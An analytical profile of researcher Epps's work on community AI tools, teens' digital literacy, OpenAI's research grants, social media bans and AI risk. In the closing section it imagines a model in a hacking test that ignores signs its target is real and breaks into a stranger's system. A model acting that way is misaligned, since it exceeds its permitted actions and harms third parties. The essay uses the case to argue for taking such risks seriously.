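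People with expertise in social justice would then compare the replies two at a time and choose the better one. They would also rate each reply from one to five on all 12 questions and highlight the words that led to each rating. Practitioners or other specialists would annotate some replies too, and the team would use their judgements as the "ground truth" for checking the other annotators.

Here is an invented example. A practitioner asks for help opening a circle about Sam, who took $200 from the rent money he shares with a housemate. The model replies that Sam needs to pay it back by Friday, and that the practitioner should first check whether they feel calm enough to lead the circle. An annotator might score the reply like this:

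| Question | Invented score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it use restorative language? | 2 | "Needs to" is one of the phrases the question discourages |
| Does it consider power and privilege? | 1 | It doesn't ask, for instance, whether the housemate is also Sam's landlord |
| Does it prompt practitioners to check their own nervous system? | 5 | It does so directly |

A second reply that suggests the practitioner ask both housemates what they need would probably score higher on the first question. The housemate who is $200 short might still prefer the first reply.

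With four models and 10 runs, every prompt produces 40 replies, or 480 ratings from each annotator who marks them all. The team planned to look for patterns in the ratings with factor analysis, which treats each rating as the result of a few underlying qualities:

rating on question j = λⱼ₁F₁ + λⱼ₂F₂ + … + εⱼ

F₁ and F₂ are qualities of a reply that nobody rates directly, such as gentleness or attention to power. Each λ measures how strongly a question reflects one of them, and ε is whatever they don't explain. An exploratory analysis would look for the number of such qualities, and a confirmatory one would check whether the proposed structure fits. The confirmatory step means little unless it uses different ratings from the exploratory one. The ratings may also be correlated because an annotator who likes a reply tends to rate it higher on every question.

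Because practitioners have little money, the team would choose the simplest and most accessible model that met their needs, not simply the one with the highest score. It also planned to test two systems of its own later. One would search a library of relevant material before answering. The team would train the other using the practitioners' values as a "constitution", a written list of principles that a second AI model uses to judge the first one's answers. Using an AI judge is much cheaper than paying people to rank thousands of answers.

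The paper describes this design but reports no model results, and none seem to have appeared since. Ferrari, Epps and the others presented a poster on the project in August 2025, and the full interview study was still in preparation that December. Until that study is published, readers can't check how the team derived six principles from nine interviews. GPT-4o and the other commercial models on the list are now well out of date, but the team could ask newer ones the same questions.

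### Whose values the score measures

Nine practitioners are enough to start a design but can't represent everyone who does this work, and only six took part in the session that set the priorities. The sample also leaves out the people for whom AI4Abolition first proposed JusticeGPT. The youngest interviewee was 27, and the team interviewed people as facilitators, not as participants who had come to a circle because of harm.

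Agreement between annotators with expertise in social justice and specialists from the same field would show that they understand the values in a similar way, but not that a reply is good advice. Someone who thinks the housemate should call the police would score many replies differently, and under this design that would count as an annotator's error.

Wang and colleagues want to measure how well models fit this community's values. They point out that commercial models already have political leanings and value preferences, which the practitioners had little say in. A practitioner deciding whether to use a model needs to know if it will keep producing advice about what people "should" do, and a general benchmark wouldn't measure that. The approach makes sense for choosing a tool for these practitioners, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that one model is fairer than another in general.

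A high score also wouldn't mean that the model helped anyone resolve a conflict. To find that out, researchers have to study what happens to the people involved. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) assigned participants to a human mediator, an AI mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly better than the humans did. It may also have been better at helping people find deals that benefited both sides, though that result was only marginally significant. The human mediators were novices, and the AI's messages more often proposed trade-offs, which suit a bargaining dispute better than a circle about violence or abuse. Still, unlike the 12 questions, an experiment of this kind could test whether JusticeGPT did what it was supposed to do.

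### Explaining bias to children

AI4Abolition also aims to teach people about AI, and in March 2025 Epps published *A Kids Book About AI Bias* for readers aged five to nine. The book explains that AI takes in a lot of information and uses it to predict patterns, so prejudice in that information can lead to predictions that keep an injustice going. It argues that AI isn't helpful if it doesn't work fairly for everyone, and that children can speak up for fairer technology. It uses large, bold type and gives readers questions to ask the next time an AI program makes a picture or suggests something online.

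Epps doesn't think biased data are the only cause of algorithmic bias, though they are the easiest to explain to a child. *AI for Abolition?* warns that blaming poor datasets can hide the inequalities of power behind a system's design. The children's book also introduces the idea of power, using the term "social hierarchy".

There are few independent reviews. On NetGalley, a site where readers review books, one reviewer thought "social hierarchy" might be too advanced even for the upper years of elementary school and recommended the book for middle and high school. Another cited the same term as a hard idea that Epps had explained well.

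## Work at UC Riverside and public positions on AI

Epps joined UC Riverside's School of Education in 2025 as an assistant professor of critical quantitative methods. Researchers in this field use statistics to study inequality and also question the statistics themselves, for instance by asking who chose the racial categories in a dataset. The job appears to be the tenure-track post that UC Riverside advertised as *Assistant or Associate Professor of Critical Quantitative Research*, with a start date as early as July 2025.

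In October 2025, New Rising Ventures, a nonprofit that supports social entrepreneurs, gave Epps its first Dáaiyah Bilal-Threats Visionary Award, Danelski reported. New Rising Ventures is an affiliate of New Media Ventures, which had funded AI4Abolition the year before. Epps is also AI expert-in-residence at Black Girls Code, according to the speakers' agency SpeakOut.

Epps's author biography at Tech Policy Press also lists Epps as founding director of the Center for Liberatory AI Research. Little else about the center is public. It isn't on Epps's CV, which runs to December 2025, and the university's article on the award mentions only AI4Abolition as an organisation Epps leads. The center may be newer than both documents. It doesn't appear to have published any research under its name so far.

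### How often teenagers question racist content

Epps's main research publication since the move is a study in *New Media & Society* with Matthew Coopilton, Devin English and Brendesha Tynes. It is about critical race digital literacy, which means recognising, critiquing and evaluating online media with attention to race and racism. In *Black and Latino teens show strong digital literacy*, Danelski (2026) explains that Epps started from a mismatch between earlier research, which had described Black teenagers as less digitally literate than their white peers, and the fact that Black and Latino teenagers produce much of the culture on social media.

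Tynes's team had already collected the data in December 2020, during the same week of diaries that Tynes and colleagues used for their mental health study. The team contacted 504 of the 1,138 adolescents in a national survey for the diaries. More than 100 Black adolescents, and similar numbers of Latino and white adolescents, reported how often they had analysed, responded to or ignored race-related content. Epps then compared the groups.

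Black and Latino adolescents reported these skills significantly more often than white adolescents. Many wrote posts calling out false information or shared articles from reputable sources.

Neither the abstract nor Danelski's article gives the size of the difference. The sample size does allow a rough lower bound. In a simple comparison of two groups of n people each, a difference in averages becomes significant at the 5 percent level when it reaches about

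d = 1.96 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. With n = 100, that is 0.28. If the gap were that small, a randomly chosen Black participant would report more of this activity than a randomly chosen white one about 58 percent of the time. The real gap may be much larger, and the threshold would shift somewhat in a model that used each day's answers separately or adjusted for other traits.

The bigger problem is what the diary measures. The number of times a teenager questions a racist post depends on two things:

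reported actions = relevant posts seen × share of them handled critically

Black and white teenagers could differ in how often they challenge misleading posts about race without differing in skill, because Black teenagers probably see more such posts. Tynes and colleagues cite a survey in which 56 percent of Black teenagers were online "almost constantly", compared with 37 percent of white teenagers. A teenager who sees ten misleading posts and challenges three would report more activity than one who sees two and challenges both.

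A teenager's report of checking a claim also doesn't show that they reached the right answer. Danelski's article describes Black and Latino teenagers as "quicker to identify false claims", but a count of how often people do something can't establish that.

This makes it easier to reconcile the result with a 2021 assessment by the Stanford History Education Group, in which Black students scored significantly lower than other groups. The Stanford researchers asked students to analyse real digital media and marked their answers, but they didn't examine reactions to race or racism. A student could be good at spotting a racist falsehood but poor at working out who paid for a website, or could challenge racist posts often but do it badly. The diary study and the Stanford assessment can therefore both be correct.

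Tests of the narrower skill provide some evidence. In *From Google Searches to Russian Disinformation*, Tynes, Stewart and colleagues (2021) gave Black and Latino adolescents four tasks with race-related material, from search results to social media posts. They report that a majority reached an "emerging" or "mastery" level in understanding the search results, although "emerging" includes people who are still learning. The participants didn't include white adolescents, so the test can't show a difference between groups either. A test with both race-related and other tasks, given to all three groups, would settle the matter.

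Epps attributes the diary result to experience. Unlike white teenagers, those who might face a racial slight at any time have had to learn to be "hyper vigilant", and they carry the habit online. Epps told Danelski that many learned these skills from dealing with online racism, "not necessarily from school-based instruction".

That may be right, but participants reported using the skills more on weekdays than at weekends, and it isn't obvious why they would if school played no part. Teenagers might discuss the news with classmates or have assignments that require them to check sources. They might also just spend their weekends on games and videos.

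If Epps is right about vigilance, the skill may harm those who use it. *The daily cost of constant watchfulness*, another diary study of adolescents from racial minorities, links racism-related vigilance to internalising problems such as anxiety and depression. The national survey was designed to test whether critical digital literacy instead protects mental health, according to *Identifying online racism*, which draws on the same data. Comparing how often each group uses the skills doesn't answer that question.

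Epps wants schools to build on what these teenagers already do and to make lessons culturally relevant in every subject, including maths. The first recommendation follows fairly naturally from the diary study, but the second needs other evidence because the study didn't test any lessons.

### OpenAI's research grants

Epps's best-known public argument of this period is about who pays for research like this. On 1 December 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. A week earlier, its lawyers had argued in court that it was not to blame for a California teenager's suicide. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) called the offer "grantwashing", by which they mean giving a pittance to research that will fail because the company withholds the information and resources the research needs.

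They compared OpenAI's grants of $5,000 to $100,000 with the US National Institute of Mental Health's median research project grant in 2024, which was $642,918. OpenAI's largest grant was less than a sixth of that, and the whole budget for the grants would have paid for about three median grants. Good research on mental health harms is expensive because it takes a series of studies, large samples, access to patients and support for participants at risk.

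Their second complaint was about data. OpenAI has records of how people use ChatGPT and has reportedly developed ways to identify users in distress. Matias and Epps thought that privacy-protected access to such records would help researchers more than anything else the company could give. They also pointed to Meta, which in 2019 gave $50,000 each to six scientists studying Instagram and well-being. According to a court ruling they quote, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing its own researchers to change their work to limit the company's liability.

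Accepting money from technology firms can make scientists' later research harder. In their own projects, Matias and Epps found that grieving families who blame a technology firm refuse to talk to researchers funded by that firm.

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) describes the programme's aims differently, as support for independent, "foundational" work on both risks and benefits that would strengthen the company's own safety efforts and the wider field. OpenAI wanted fairly small outputs, such as datasets, scoring rubrics and studies of slang that safety software might miss. A hundred thousand dollars can pay for a good dataset, so the comparison with federal grants is a little unfair to the programme as OpenAI designed it.

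One weakness of the design is that the sample topics OpenAI (2025) listed are mostly about improving the product, such as how a chatbot should adjust its tone for teenagers or support someone who is grieving. None is directly about whether using a chatbot makes people ill, although applicants could propose other topics.

Matias and Epps go too far when they write that underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results and that the strategy works every time. Epps's own career includes a counterexample. A $50,000 Spotify research fellowship, within OpenAI's range, led to a study that was informative and not especially flattering to Spotify. The listening data of 200,000 subscribers made the study possible, which weakens the argument about money but strengthens the one about records.

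By 28 January 2026 OpenAI had received more than 1,000 applications and notified the successful applicants, whom its announcement did not name. At $100,000 each, the budget would cover 20 projects, or at most 2 percent of the applications. A larger programme followed in September, which OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) sets out:

| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
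| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | AI and mental health | Generative AI and people aged 13 to 17 |
| Total | Up to $2 million | $5 million |
| Single grant | $5,000 to $100,000 | Up to $1 million |
| Who chooses | OpenAI's researchers and experts | OpenAI's experts and advisers |
| Access to ChatGPT usage records | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The largest grants, at a million dollars, exceed the federal median, so the complaint about size no longer applies to them. OpenAI also made independence a criterion, asking whether a project could produce trustworthy findings even if they were unfavourable to AI companies. But researchers must send the company an interim update, and OpenAI may prefer projects that involve ChatGPT. It encourages publication but does not require it, so a grantee could choose not to publish an unwelcome result.

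Another commitment has better terms on that point. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network on AI and children, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. Teams in the network keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. The same month, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced the expansion of a programme to give up to 200,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT. This doesn't give them information about what happened in other people's conversations with it, which Matias and Epps had asked for.

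They proposed instead that AI firms commit 3 to 5 percent of their annual research budgets to independent safety science. The idea comes from the sociologist Alondra Nelson and is modeled on the Human Genome Project, which from 1990 set aside that share for research on the ethical, legal and social questions raised by genetics. Two million dollars would be 3 to 5 percent of a research budget of $40 million to $67 million, a tiny fraction of OpenAI's.

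Funding set as a percentage would grow with the company, but it wouldn't determine who chooses the projects. If the companies chose them, a bigger fund could make more scientists dependent on those companies. Matias and Epps say the money should be "genuinely-independent" but don't describe a body that would distribute it. They also write that nobody can yet say whether ChatGPT caused particular deaths or whether generative AI will bring a wave of mental health crises.

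### Social media bans for children

Epps also wants companies, rather than families, to be responsible for keeping children safe online. In a 2026 interview for Echoing Green's *Leader Lens*, they said that bans on social media for children, like those in Australia and France, "are not the best idea". Epps argued that no research shows a ban improves young people's mental health or prevents their exploitation, and that the evidence that social media harms mental health is less clear than people assume. Epps doubted that governments could enforce bans, called them "a little bit like political theater", and said it would be easier to regulate a handful of companies than millions of households. Epps was more worried that politicians would count a ban as a victory and lose interest in holding the companies accountable.

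Australia's law doesn't fit this description very well, because it regulates technology companies. Since December 2025 it has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million and no penalties for children or parents. Epps's objection applies better to what the law doesn't regulate, since a platform can comply and still show a 16-year-old the same feed as before.

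Supporters of bans can also cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that parents face a collective action problem. A child who is the only one in class without an account misses out on the others' social life, so few parents want to go first. If all the children lose their accounts at once, each child misses less. Epps's own experience supports this argument more than they seem to notice. During an "analog year" with a basic phone, Epps took a trip to Vermont and found parking meters that accepted only coins or a QR code. They concluded that individuals can't easily solve such problems alone, and a ban is one way to solve them collectively.

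The lack of evidence is a fair criticism, but it applies to Epps's proposal too. They want heavy sanctions for "the harms that we assume they are producing", and if those harms are too uncertain to justify a ban, they are also a weak basis for sanctions. A supporter of a ban could add that nobody can measure the effect of a national ban until a country tries one.

Epps accepts that last point and expects the bans to work as a natural experiment, with some countries adopting them and others not. The usual estimate would be:

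effect = (change in countries with a ban) − (change in countries without one)

If the share of teenagers with serious distress fell from 30 to 27 percent in Australia and from 30 to 29 percent in a similar country, the estimated effect would be a fall of two percentage points. This estimate is correct only if the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If some teenagers keep their accounts, the estimate will understate the effect of leaving social media. Unlike patients in a drug trial, Australian teenagers also know which group they are in, which could influence their answers about how they feel.

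Australia's online safety regulator announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts, so the law had some effect. But one teenager can have several accounts and open new ones, and this early figure doesn't measure anyone's mental health.

Tynes and colleagues found that the Black adolescents in the December 2020 diaries reported an average of 2.8 positive race-related experiences online a day, about as many as their experiences of discrimination and traumatic videos combined. A ban would take away some of both, while rules about what platforms recommend could, at least in principle, reduce the harmful experiences and keep the positive ones. This may be the best argument from Epps's own field, but Epps didn't raise it in the interview.

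### Recommendation systems and generative AI

Epps finds it odd that people hate generative AI but are comfortable with software that picks their films and songs. Epps told Echoing Green that generative AI depends on stolen intellectual property and contributes to deepfakes, but that recommendation systems feed political polarisation and disproportionately harm Black people and other marginalised groups. Epps acknowledged the irony of making this case on TikTok. Their short videos on TikTok and other platforms have had more than 25 million views.

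They are right that familiarity isn't a sign of safety, but Epps's own results don't show that recommendation algorithms and chatbots are equally harmful. The Spotify study found that recommendations roughly matched existing listening, and the YouTube audit didn't measure effects on viewers. Unlike a playlist, a chatbot answers a distressed person directly, in private, for as long as that person keeps typing. The article with Matias treats this as an urgent subject for research. That is compatible with their point about familiarity, but it gives people a good reason to worry about chatbots in particular.

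### Fear of models and fear of their owners

Epps dismisses the fear that AI will doom humanity. In the interview, they said that the people doing harm are the "oligarchs" who run AI companies and, above all, those who finance them. In Epps's view, these people use the technology to gain wealth and control, mostly by influencing the political system that is supposed to regulate them. Epps wished more people were scared of them and fewer were scared of models that might "rise up against us", an idea Epps compared to fan fiction.

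Other scholars share the concern about concentrated power. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, contributors to a journal issue discuss how a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what computer scientists can publish about the AI industry. This is a serious concern even if AI models always do what their owners want.

But a model could also do damage that its owners never wanted. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that the target is a simulation, but a configuration error has connected the model to the internet. The model sees signs that the target is real, ignores them and breaks into a stranger's computer system.

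Greed and political influence couldn't fully explain the break-in, because no executive or investor would have wanted it. The break-in would not be an uprising, and Epps could fairly reply that people built the model, set up the test and made the error. But the model's own behaviour would also be part of the cause, and a more capable model that behaved the same way could do much more damage.

The two fears often support the same regulation. A company that has captured its regulator can release a reckless model more easily, and strict liability would give owners a reason to fix it. But the fears have different implications for who should have the technology. A model that keeps operating despite signs that it is doing real damage would be dangerous even in the hands of a community group, including in the tools that AI4Abolition hopes to build, whereas a community group's model would be safe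 if owners were the whole problem.
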